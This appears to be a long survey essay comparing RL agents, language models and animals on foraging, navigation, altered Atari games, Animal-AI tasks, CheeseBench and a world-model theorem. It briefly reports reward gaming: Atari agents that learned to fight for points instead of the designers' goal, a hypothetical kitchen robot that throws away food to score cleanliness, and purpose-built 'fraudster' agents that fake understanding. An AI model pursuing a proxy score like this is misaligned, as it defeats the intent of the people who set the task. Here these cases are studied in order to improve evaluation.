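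The best evidence for general learning comes from rewired animals. In a 2000 experiment, researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, although not quite as well as usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes also process the echoes partly in regions that normally handle vision. These regions apparently don't come with fixed programs for one sense.

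Rewiring experiments test only the *neocortex*, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, which *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes as the brain's main computing region. Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that lack both the neocortex and the hippocampus, and the results fit that description poorly. These mice solved the labyrinth within hours, applied what they had learned to similar problems, and remembered the task for weeks. Their learning was delayed mainly because they explored inefficiently. Rapid learning of routes therefore doesn't depend on the neocortex. It could still depend on general learning mechanisms elsewhere in the brain, so the result doesn't refute the broader hypothesis.

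The fostered deer mice are harder to explain by general learning, because a general learner should pick up the burrowing style of the family that raised it, and these mice did not. But a brain that learns most of what it does could still inherit one skill. The disagreement is about how much specialised information comes from the genome and how much from experience, as *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* itself describes it.

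In several well-studied cases, it is hard to separate what evolution supplies from what experience adds. Zador points to neurons in the rat hippocampus that respond to particular places and begin to form a map when a pup first explores outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map comes from experience. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes a similar combination. Mice learned the layout of a new arena by wandering around it before anything had frightened them. When a threat came, they tended to take the shortest route to shelter, without having to learn from experience that short routes are better.

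Mice learn quickly because evolution has already determined which facts about the arena are worth learning and how to use them, though each mouse still has to learn where the shelter is. An RL agent in the same position usually has to learn both the shelter's location and how to use it from reward. If the designer gives it no preference for short escapes, it has to learn that preference by being caught on long ones.

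### Evolution as an outer loop

Zador describes an animal as the product of two nested processes, an outer loop of evolution that adjusts the genome over generations and an inner loop of learning that adjusts the brain during one life. Training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do in animals, so he suggests that supervised learning (training on labelled examples) could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution". The same argument could apply to RL that starts from random weights.

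*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares the outer loop to running a business when the only feedback is whether it went bankrupt. The inner loop's signals, such as a taste, a bump or a drop of water, are far more frequent, but they are only proxies for survival and can mislead the learner. The slow outer loop keeps them roughly in line with survival, because animals that enjoy the wrong things leave fewer descendants. RL agents have no such check unless an engineer notices that the reward is wrong.

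One objection is that this picture doesn't fit how people build AI. Evolution produced the brain's learning rules as well as its starting connections. In AI, people wrote PPO, convolutional networks and the other standard methods, and used automated training to set the weights. An outer search is also slow, because it has to run a whole inner lifetime to score each candidate. It can tune a few settings, but it would struggle to invent a complicated learning algorithm from scratch. If this is right, the closest thing in AI to evolution's outer loop is researchers who understand most of what they are designing.

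The usual reply is that training sometimes produces a learning ability that nobody programmed. A large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, and the networks that Jensen reviews adapt to new tasks in a similar way. Much of the disagreement is about whether this counts as a learning algorithm or just as a learned skill. It seems fair to say that people designed the training method and that training shaped much of the resulting learning ability.

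### Running both loops at once

Researchers can also simulate evolution and learning together. In an experiment on the evolution of eyes, for example, each agent's "genes" might set the number, position and resolution of its eyes. Each agent would then learn to navigate by RL during its lifetime. The agents that earned the most reward would pass on altered copies of their genes but not their learned weights, so each new agent would have to learn to see from scratch with slightly different eyes.

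The length of a lifetime would affect which eyes evolve. Over a long lifetime, learning could compensate for a poor eye, so there would be little selection pressure to improve it. If lifetimes were short, selection would favour eyes that make the task easy to learn, even if another design could do better after more practice. Zador's contest between the two imaginary species applies here, with the eye as the inherited part.

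*Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) applies a simpler version of the idea to colour. It treats evolution as an optimisation problem, in which a program adjusts an eye's colour sensitivities to suit a task while discouraging abrupt changes. The simulation reconstructs the main steps in the line that led to primates. Early vertebrates had four kinds of colour receptor about 518 million years ago, early mammals had only two, and primates regained a third. This result shows that the demands of particular tasks could have driven the sequence, but not that they did. Evolution also supplies sensors, whereas RL in the meadow could not change the agent's grey 86-by-155-pixel camera.

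The amount of experience in the two-loop experiment depends on whether we count one agent's steps or the whole simulation's, and either count is correct. Suppose there are 100 generations of 100 agents, and each agent learns for a million steps. The best agent in the last generation learns its task in one million steps, but the whole simulation takes 10 billion, which is 10,000 times as many.

### Whose trials count?

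The same choice arises with real animals. A defender of RL can point out that evolution did an enormous amount of a mouse's training, through what Zador himself calls "countless quadrillions of individuals" over hundreds of millions of years. By comparison, 49 hours in a virtual meadow is very little.

But an ancestor's life isn't equivalent to a training run. Whether a mouse survived and bred depended mostly on things other than finding objects in grass, such as its immune system, digestion and fur. Each life affected the genome through little more than its number of offspring, and anything the lineage acquired had to fit in that genome. The agent received 1.75 million images of 13,330 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, that is about 23 gigabytes, some 30 times what a human-sized genome can hold. The comparison is crude because most of those pixels were redundant, but it shows that the number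 of ancestral lives is a poor measure of the information a newborn inherits.

The agent also benefited from work done before its final training run. Its convolutional layers come from a design based partly on the structure of animals' visual systems, and people chose its reward and training schedule. Pham and Dao used about 150 hours of graphics-processor time on the robustness half of the competition, but they estimated that training one network for it took six to eight hours. Most of the computing therefore went into other runs, and the winning network benefited from what they learned from networks that failed. A comparison that counts evolution's trials as part of the mouse's experience should also count this work as part of the agent's. Because the people who did the work had evolved brains, a strict count would include much of evolution on both sides.

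Leaving evolution out altogether favours the agent's critics. A comparison that starts when the mouse enters the labyrinth is still useful for predicting which learner will cope sooner with an unfamiliar building, but it doesn't show whether the mouse learns better or just starts with an advantage.

Agents also have an advantage that a count of training steps doesn't show. A mouse that has learned the way to water can't pass the route on to its young through its genes. But once one network has spent 49 simulated hours learning to forage, any number of copies can start with its weights, and each can forage in the meadow immediately, just as a newly hatched spider can hunt. Comparing a newborn animal with a network that has random weights therefore biases the result towards the animal, and using one of these copies instead biases it towards the network.

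## Do the learned skills survive a change of task?

A copy of a trained network can forage in the meadow straight away because it was trained on that task. Fog and poor light change how the meadow looks but not what the agent should do. A change of task alters the rules, the layout or the goal. For example, an opponent may behave differently, or the walls may have moved. An agent can then fail even if it sees perfectly well, because the actions it learned no longer work.

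### Atari games made easier

Altering a task often makes it harder, so a lower score may reflect only the extra difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari games easier. They couldn't edit the games' code, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running.

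Their main example is Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. In the altered version, the opponent stands still from the moment it hits the ball until the player returns it. This removes a clue that a person watching the ball doesn't need but an agent may rely on. Earlier work had found that agents do rely on the opponent's paddle, even though maps of the pixels that influence them highlight the ball as well as both paddles. Knowing where an agent attends is therefore not enough to determine how it uses what it sees there.

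The researchers tested PPO, DQN, three refinements of DQN, and IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of an agent at once. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 930 hours of play at the usual 60 frames per second, and then played 32 altered versions of 17 games with no further training. For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

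These are typical scores before and after some of the changes:

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | cars don't move | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite | ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
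| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Bank Heist | police cars replace two banks | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Space Invaders | shields three pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change didn't clearly make the game simpler. They did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because they were tired or because their favourite routes didn't work in the new maze. IMPALA held up best of the agents that learned from the raw screen, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The PPO agent outscored the average participant in 12 of the original games but in only two of the altered ones.

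Simplifying the agents' visual input helped with some changes to the games. Two versions of PPO that received masks showing the objects without the background still won the altered Pong by about 12 points. But both scored nothing in Kangaroo when the monkeys and coconuts were removed, so knowing where the objects are isn't enough when the way to earn points has changed.

### What the players knew beforehand

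The people had some advantages over the agents. An instruction page for Freeway explained the goal and the controls, and included a notice that all the cars had stopped. The agents received no notice of any change. Adults also know what a car or a ladder is, whether that knowledge is learned or partly innate. When they see a kangaroo separated from her joey, they can guess at a goal that may not be clear from the score alone.

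The people could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, which was enough time for several attempts, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. Everyone played the original game first, and no control group played the original twice, so some of the improvement may just be practice. A closer comparison would give people no description of the change and score only their first attempt, or would train the agents further on the altered game.

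The main measure exaggerates the contrast too. If $M$ is a player's score and $R$ the score of random play on the same version, the change in performance is

$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In the original Pong, the PPO agent scores 38.6 points above random play, which scores −20.6 in both versions. In the altered version, the agent scores only 5.6 points above random play, a loss of 85 per cent. People improve from 5.4 points above random play to 8.4, a gain of 55 per cent. Both lose the altered match, the agent by 15 points and the people by 12. The participants were novices with a lot of room to improve (professional testers win the original by 14.6 points), while the agent started near the maximum. In seven of the 15 altered games, at least one of the six kinds of agent beat the average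 participant, although picking the best of six favours the agents.

These objections make the size of the gap hard to judge, but they don't explain the collapses. The PPO agent had hundreds of hours of practice at Kangaroo and scored 0 once the dangers were gone, while people with half an hour of practice did better than they had with the dangers present.

The reason the agents collapsed is less certain. Blüml and colleagues conclude that they choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, which fits Pong well. In Kangaroo, though, punching monkeys earns points, and the agents had learned to fight instead of rescuing the joey. Removing the monkeys took away the source of reward they had learned to use. They had arguably learned the task defined by the score rather than the one the designers intended.

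Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, is harder to interpret. MDQN, a refinement of DQN, fell from 34 points to almost 0 when the cars stopped, but it scored 40 in another version with stopped cars, whose name suggests that they stand at the edge of the screen. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, with 35 points in the first version and 11 in the second. So how well each agent crossed a road of stationary cars depended on where the cars stood. An agent that has learned to wait for a car to pass, for instance, might wait forever in front of one that doesn't move.

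### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

Atari games were made to entertain people, so an agent's failure in one can be hard to trace to a particular missing ability. Psychologists who study animals have spent a century designing tasks that test for particular abilities. The Animal-AI Environment recreates many of these tasks in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. The agent sees the arena from its own position, collects green or yellow spheres as food and avoids harmful zones. Its nine actions combine moving forwards or backwards with turning.

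In the foraging task, a tree drops ten pieces of food and the agent has to collect them before its health runs out. *The Animal-AI Environment* compares PPO and Dreamer-v3, an RL algorithm that learns a world model and practises inside it. Each trained for one million steps on 64-by-64-pixel images. An agent following a hand-written rule served as an example of near-optimal play. It headed for any food it detected and, when stuck, moved forwards while turning left or right at random.

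Over 100 trials, both learners did about as well as the rule and far better than random movement. Dreamer-v3's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the rule's. This is a respectable result, since the learners had to recognise food in an image, while the rule was given the type of each object its simulated rays hit. But the result is limited, because a few lines of code can solve the task and the agents were tested on the same task they had practised.

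Only one of the two algorithms learned the task when it required an extra action. In a version of the chamber that psychologists use to teach rats to press levers, the agent had to press a button before it could collect the food. After two million steps of training from scratch, Dreamer-v3 had learned to do this, but PPO was no better than chance, even with a training schedule that first placed it right in front of the button. A random agent rarely presses the button and then finds the food, so at first PPO has almost no successes to learn from.

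### Agents and children

The full Animal-AI Testbed has 900 tasks in ten levels, which range from collecting food in an open arena to using a block to pull food out of a harmful zone. Each level has 30 tasks in three variants. Researchers first used it for a competition in which entrants had to train their agents without seeing the tests. *The Animal-AI Environment* later added PPO, Dreamer-v3, a hand-written rule and a random agent, and calculated where each would have finished among 64 entries:

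| Agent | Training steps | Had practised on test tasks | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr (customised PPO) | 70 million | no | 1 |
| ironbar (customised PPO) | 20 million | no | 2 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million | yes, one variant of each | 25 |
| Hand-written rule | none | no | 27 |
| Random agent | none | no | 60 |
| Standard PPO | 25 million | yes, one variant of each | 61 |

Standard PPO finished behind the random agent even though it had trained on a third of the tests. The two winners used customised versions of the same algorithm, and one of them trained for fewer steps. Standard PPO's result is therefore weak evidence of what PPO can learn in general. The winners' designers had built their own training tasks, and the choice of tasks may have mattered more than the amount of training.

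Even the winners did significantly worse overall than 59 children aged 6 to 10, who each tried four tasks per level. The winners beat the children at collecting food in the open and roughly matched them on the preferences level, where the agent has to choose between rewards. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which describes a related environment with a limbed agent, summarises the competition differently. It agrees about food retrieval, but the only other areas where it says the best agents weren't significantly worse than a child are numerosity and internal modelling (coping with periods of darkness).

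Before the test, the children had years of experience with objects that roll, fall and block the view. They may also have seen the test at a higher resolution. Its current version shows human players an image of 1,200 by 800 pixels, while the agents Trrrrr and ironbar received images of 84 by 84 pixels.

The children also struggled with the levels on causal reasoning, numerosity, and *object permanence* with working memory. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In one task, the agent sees food in the middle of a harmful zone. The lights go out, the food rolls behind a wall, and the agent has to work out where it went.

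Success on one such task is weak evidence of the ability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a collection of more than 13,000 object-permanence tests and 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses. Some are "fraudsters", built to look as if they understand hidden objects when they don't. A fraudster might always go to the place where the food was last visible, which works if the food stops just behind the edge of the wall but fails if it rolls farther. Researchers need many variations to tell a fraudster from an agent that does understand hidden objects. They face the same difficulty with animals and infants, whose ways of tracking hidden objects are still in dispute.

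### Training on many tasks

The Atari agents had little reason to prepare for change, because each had practised a single game with fixed rules. Training can reward adaptation directly if the tasks keep changing and the agent has several attempts at each. The aim is then to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right]$$

where $T$ is a randomly chosen task, $K$ the number of attempts at it and $R_k$ the return from attempt *k*. The agent keeps its memory from one attempt to the next.

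Suppose one of two levers opens a gate, and in each task either lever is equally likely to be the one that works. An agent that always pulls the left lever can expect 1.5 successes in three attempts at a task. An agent that tries the left lever, remembers the result and switches if necessary can expect 2.5, made up of 0.5 on the first attempt and 1 on each of the other two. Training therefore favours the agent that learns from its first attempt. If the left lever worked in every task, an agent that always pulled it would succeed on all three attempts, and training would not favour checking whether it had worked.

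DeepMind applied this idea on a large scale with AdA (2023). It trained the agent by RL in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world whose tasks vary in layout, rules and goals. With its weights frozen, AdA could then adapt within a few attempts to tasks it had not seen before, much as the networks that Jensen reviews adapt through their internal activity. Learning from reward therefore does not inevitably produce the brittleness of the Atari agents.

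AdA's new tasks came from the same world as its training tasks. An agent that has learned to find out which objects to combine in XLand might do no better than PPO in a game with a different screen and controls. Other researchers also can't easily check this, because XLand isn't freely available.

### Rodent tasks as text

Large language models can also adapt to a new task without changing their weights, though they are trained mostly to predict text, with reward introduced later. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) gave 13 of these models nine tasks based on experiments with mice and rats, such as finding a platform in a water maze or moving to another compartment before a shock. The model receives each maze as a drawing made of keyboard characters and its reward as a number. It can go forward, turn left, turn right or stay. Its instructions recommend repeating what earns reward but never state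 the goal. It can also write itself notes of up to 500 characters.

| Player | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% |
| Best open-weight model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 68.0% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| Simple RL program | 31.2% |

The simple RL program kept a table of the value of each action in each situation. It learned to press the lever in 98 per cent of trials and to avoid the shock in all of them, but it never solved a maze meant to test spatial learning. Claude Opus 4.7, made by Anthropic, succeeded in all ten trials of a maze that requires remembering which arms one has already visited. The success rate was about 70 per cent for rodents and at most 10 per cent for the open-weight models. But most of the leading commercial models avoided the shock in only 10 to 40 per cent of trials, compared with the 70 per cent that Bugaud gives for rats.

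The lead over rodents is less secure than it appears in the table. Bugaud drew each maze in three ways and counted only the best result for each task. Using just the standard map lowers the models' averages by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, a range that includes the rodent figure. No rodent took these tests. Bugaud estimated the animals' success rates after several training sessions from published learning curves, and calls the estimates order-of-magnitude reference points.

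Bugaud argues that the benchmark measures a model together with its *interface*, the software that controls what the model sees and how it acts. The best open-weight model scored 57 per cent when the interface included one past exchange and 27 per cent when it included ten. The model scored 52 per cent when it could choose up to four actions at a time and 20 per cent when it could choose up to 16. Some of this variation is noise, since scores ranged from 31 to 47 per cent across runs with the same default settings. Still, a low score may reflect poor settings as much as a lack of ability.

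The text format also removes most of the perception problem. A rat in a water maze can't see the platform and has to work out its position from landmarks around the pool. In CheeseBench the "hidden" platform appears on the map as a symbol, and a program that looks for the symbol and takes the shortest route succeeds every time. The model has to discover that the symbol is worth reaching, but it doesn't have to locate the platform from landmarks or swim there. When Bugaud used images instead, the best open-weight model dropped from 68 to 43 per cent, though he blames poor image quality. The models may also have read about these famous mazes in training.

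ARC-AGI-3 avoids familiar experiments by using new interactive tasks, all of which people can solve. A high score would be good evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar task by interacting with it. But like CheeseBench, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test bodily control, because the system only chooses its moves and doesn't physically carry them out.

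## What do these tasks show about the abilities that general agency requires?

General agency is the ability to pursue many different goals in many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. A general agent would need sight, memory and some idea of what its actions will do. Foraging seems to require these abilities too, but an agent can forage well without having all of them, so success at foraging or navigation isn't necessarily a step towards general agency. To find out which abilities an agent needed, researchers have to remove them and test whether it still performs well.

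### Enough for the task, or necessary for it

If an agent with memory finds food in a maze nine times out of ten, its success shows that memory is enough for this maze when combined with the rest of the agent's design, but not that the maze requires memory. To show that, experimenters would have to train similar agents without memory for just as long and find that they fail. Even then, the result would apply only to agents of that kind. It is easier to show that the maze doesn't require memory, because one successful agent without memory is enough.

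By this standard, some of the tasks required memory and others didn't. The blind agents almost never reached their goal without memory, and the memoryless agents in ForageWorld died much sooner. But agents without recurrence did well on the moving dots, and adding memory to the two-layer network in the meadow slightly lowered its score. Memory matters most when the current observation leaves out something important, as it does for a blind agent but rarely does for one in the meadow.

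The amount of training can change the verdict. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. These are the shares of new puzzles that each network solved:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
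|---|---|---|
| DRC (recurrent, laid out like the board) | 80% | 99% |
| Residual | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (uses an explicit world model) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent, without the board's layout | 5% | 74% |

Two networks without recurrence solve more than 90 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles by a billion training steps, although recurrence looks almost essential after only 20 million. Recurrence is not enough by itself either, because the recurrent network that did not preserve the board's layout did worse than both of them. An explicit world model also proved unnecessary. DRC runs through its layers several times before each move, and since the whole board is visible, recurrence probably helps more by giving the network extra time to compute than by storing facts.

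The evidence on gaze control is similarly mixed. An agent that sees the whole scene sharply doesn't need it. Among agents with a small view, those whose window was fixed on their own marker failed in PhysEnv, and those with a wrist camera usually failed once the shelf had moved. In the simpler grid world, though, it hardly mattered how the window moved. Some of these tasks clearly required the agent to look around, but they may not have required it to learn how, since a camera programmed to sweep from side to side might also have found the shelf.

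### How much vision does foraging demand?

In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) varied how much vision a task demanded without changing its rules. Their agent moves through a grassy field, which it sees as a colour image of 160 by 120 pixels. Its satiety, the opposite of hunger, ranges from 0 to 100 and falls steadily. The reward at each moment is the current satiety, and the agent dies when satiety reaches 0. Five kinds of object raise satiety by 10 to 50 points, and five kinds of poison lower it by 5 to 25.

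The versions differ only in the pictures on the objects. In the easiest version, every food is a red apple and every poison is a blue apple. In the others, the agent has to tell apart striped patches, handwritten digits or small photographs, and each kind of object has its own category of photograph.

A linear network, which essentially adds up weighted pixel values, survived fairly well among the apples but did poorly everywhere else. An ordinary network without memory did much better with the stripes and digits, but barely better when photographs marked the food. In that task, only agents with recurrent memory lived for more than a few hundred frames, while an agent that does nothing lives for 200. The standard memoryless networks were smaller, with 32 units per layer instead of 128, but changing their size made little difference to their survival.

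Agents with memory lived longer in every version, though apparently for different reasons. With the apples and stripes, agents with and without memory were equally good at choosing food over poison, so those with memory must have lived longer because they behaved better in other respects. With the photographs, memory made the agents better at choosing food over poison, perhaps because they combined several views of an object as they approached it, much as the agents in the moving-dot task combined several frames.

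Sokoloski and colleagues also gave some agents a direct reading of their satiety. These agents lived considerably longer, in part because the reading helped them avoid overeating and using up the food. Agents with memory could estimate their satiety without the reading, presumably from what they had recently eaten. Memory therefore partly made up for a missing sense, and an animal that can feel its hunger may need less memory for this purpose.

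Agents didn't always do worse with more difficult pictures. The more capable agents survived longer with pictures of stripes than with pictures of apples, because the stripes indicated how nourishing each food was, whereas all the red apples looked alike.

A task generally requires only as much ability as its easiest solution needs, so a longer life or a higher score is evidence of an ability only if there is no easier way to achieve it without that ability. The linear agent needed only to tell red from blue to collect apples, though someone watching might think it could recognise food. Similarly, the Pong agents could follow the opponent's paddle because nothing in the original game penalised it.

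### Sorting games by what makes them hard

In *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the difficulty of seeing from the difficulty of learning what to do. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 500 levels and then played levels it had never seen.

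To measure perceptual difficulty, the researchers trained agents on three kinds of input: the normal screen, a mask that separated objects from background, and a mask that labelled every type of object. If the masks greatly improve an agent's results, much of the game's difficulty lies in interpreting the screen.

To measure learning difficulty, the researchers gave every agent the labelled masks and made rewards rarer but larger. In the most extreme version, if a coin is normally worth 1 point, the agent instead gets 4 points for a random quarter of the coins and nothing for the rest. The average reward and the best way to play stay the same, but the agent learns from a noisier signal. A game counts as hard to learn if this change makes the agent perform worse.

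| | Easier to learn | Harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to see | Fruitbot, Jumper, Miner, Heist, Chaser, Bossfight | Bigfish, Leaper |
| Harder to see | Caveflyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, Coinrun, Ninja, Climber, Starpilot | Maze |

The researchers then tested whether this classification was useful. They trained a visual network to predict the next frame of a game, which taught it, without any reward, to pick out moving objects. Agents that used this network did better on the games in the bottom row but not on those in the top row, a benefit that an average over all 16 games would have hidden. The network helped least in Leaper, where the player needs to distinguish objects by colour, which the network discards.

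The categories are relative, because Govindarajan and colleagues scaled each score between the lowest and highest in the set. "Harder to learn" here means only that the agent does worse when rewards become less regular, not that the game requires more memory or planning. Still, the table is a good reason not to treat a high average on Procgen as evidence of good visual perception, since half the games require relatively little of it.

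### Is reward enough?

If agents develop only the abilities they need, one way to make them more capable is to put them in more demanding environments. David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues made a strong version of this argument in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that a sufficiently powerful agent that keeps increasing its reward must eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands, as TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* explains.

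"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they belong, follow conversations to predict future messes, and persuade children to make fewer. Maximising this single reward would therefore require perception, motor control, memory, language and social intelligence, and no one would have to define these abilities separately.

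TechTalks calls natural evolution proof that the hypothesis is sound in principle, if survival counts as the reward. That conclusion seems too quick, because selection isn't a form of reward maximisation if Hamidi and Deacon are right. Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a designer, but not that a neural network can get there by the kind of learning that PPO performs.

The article's main objections are practical. A simulation that started with the earliest life would need an impossible amount of computing power, while one that started with our recent ancestors would have to include a world already full of complicated, interdependent species. A designer who gives a robot limbs and a camera has already supplied some of what evolution produced. The reward is also hard to specify, because a robot rewarded for making a kitchen cleaner could throw away all the food. One reader commented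 that a simulation needs to include only the things that affect the agent, which weakens the objection about simulation but not the one about rewards.

I expect defenders of the hypothesis to accept most of this, since they claim only that a *sufficiently* powerful agent would succeed and offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

 That also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any failure to a weak learner or an undemanding environment.

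The experiments on trained agents give some support to each side. AdA learned to adapt to new tasks because its training kept changing the task, as the hypothesis predicts. But SUGARL did much worse without its extra reward for looking in useful places, and Swift also had a reward for where it pointed its camera. These are still rewards, so learning from reward was enough in a sense, but people had to work out which rewards to give.

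### Bodies first, or language first?

In 2023, Zador and a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed a different priority, an *embodied Turing test* that compares an artificial animal with a real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump between trees. In Alan Turing's original test, by contrast, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages.

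The main argument for this test is that sensing and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years before language appeared, so language and abstract thought probably depend on those older abilities. If so, a machine that could match a squirrel would be most of the way to human intelligence. Matching a whole animal also allows fewer shortcuts than mastering a single video game, because an animal has to do many things with the same body.

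But engineers don't have to develop abilities in the order evolution did. A test of resemblance can also penalise a machine for succeeding in a different way. Ace hits the ball earlier than people do, so an observer could easily tell it from a human player, but it still wins matches. Beavers are also specialists, so a machine that built excellent dams would show only that it had the abilities dam-building requires, which may be much less than general agency.

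Language models are the best evidence that abstract competence can come without a body. They write programs and solve mathematical problems, and in CheeseBench one of them exceeded the estimated success rate of rodents. As in the argument about memory, a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system needs a body of its own to have abstract competence.

Bodies may still matter. TechTalks points out that language leaves out much sensory experience, as well as the speaker's goals and needs, and that listeners fill the gaps from their own knowledge. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, so they may benefit from those people's experience, just as a mouse benefits from its ancestors' survival. If general agency includes acting in physical environments, which neither CheeseBench nor ARC-AGI-3 tests, competence with text is only part of it.

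### A proof that some agents need a world model

Ablation experiments can show that one kind of agent fails without a certain ability, but an agent with a different design might still succeed without it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about every agent that performs well enough, whatever its design. The paper responds in part to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an agent can sense the world as it acts, without building an internal representation of it.

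*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" can cover anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as any set of estimates of the probabilities that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, provided the errors stay within a known limit.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state completely, the probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

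A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, it must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as an ideal agent would.

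Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each probability $p$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.022 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that is only a tenth as successful as the ideal one must have an accurate model if it maintains that ratio on very long goals.

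### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a stiff gate opens 70 per cent of the time when pushed, then closes again. An investigator who doesn't know this figure can find it by offering an ideal agent a series of choices. In each, the agent steps left or right, then pushes the gate ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the gate opens at most *r* times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the gate opens more than *r* times.

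| *r* | Chance of success after stepping left | Chance of success after stepping right | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The agent switches from right to left when *r* reaches 7. An ideal agent would switch at that point only if the gate's probability of opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the investigator has learned the approximate probability without touching the gate. With 100 pushes, the agent would switch at 70, which narrows the range to 0.694 to 0.704.

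A less capable agent gives a less precise answer. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then choose either side at 6 or 7, so its first step to the left might come at 6, 7 or 8.

The investigator can repeat this procedure for every state and action to recover the whole model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even though their agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The model's average error fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

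### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain a world model in this sense without predicting anything.

Myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result, are an exception. If the goal is to have the gate open after one action, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that is. Pushing is the right choice if it works 70 per cent of the time and pulling works 20 per cent of the time, and it is still the right choice if those figures are 30 and 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's choices need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities.

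The theorem also implies little about agents with only one goal, which include most of those that researchers have compared with animals. The agent in the meadow always heads for the same target, and an Atari agent always tries to raise the same score. Neither has to answer the range of questions that the proof relies on. Even an agent that meets the standard may encode little information about rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the formula allows an error of almost 0.005 at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$, nearly five times the probability itself.

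Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem could help explain how animals came to have world models. An animal that must get such tasks right the first time, perhaps because a mistake could kill it, would need a model even if it lived alone in a simple environment. But the proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which isn't true if the animal can die. It is also unclear whether any animal pursues a wide enough range of goals for the theorem to apply.

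*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every choice between two options and still pass, so its choices would be no evidence of a world model.

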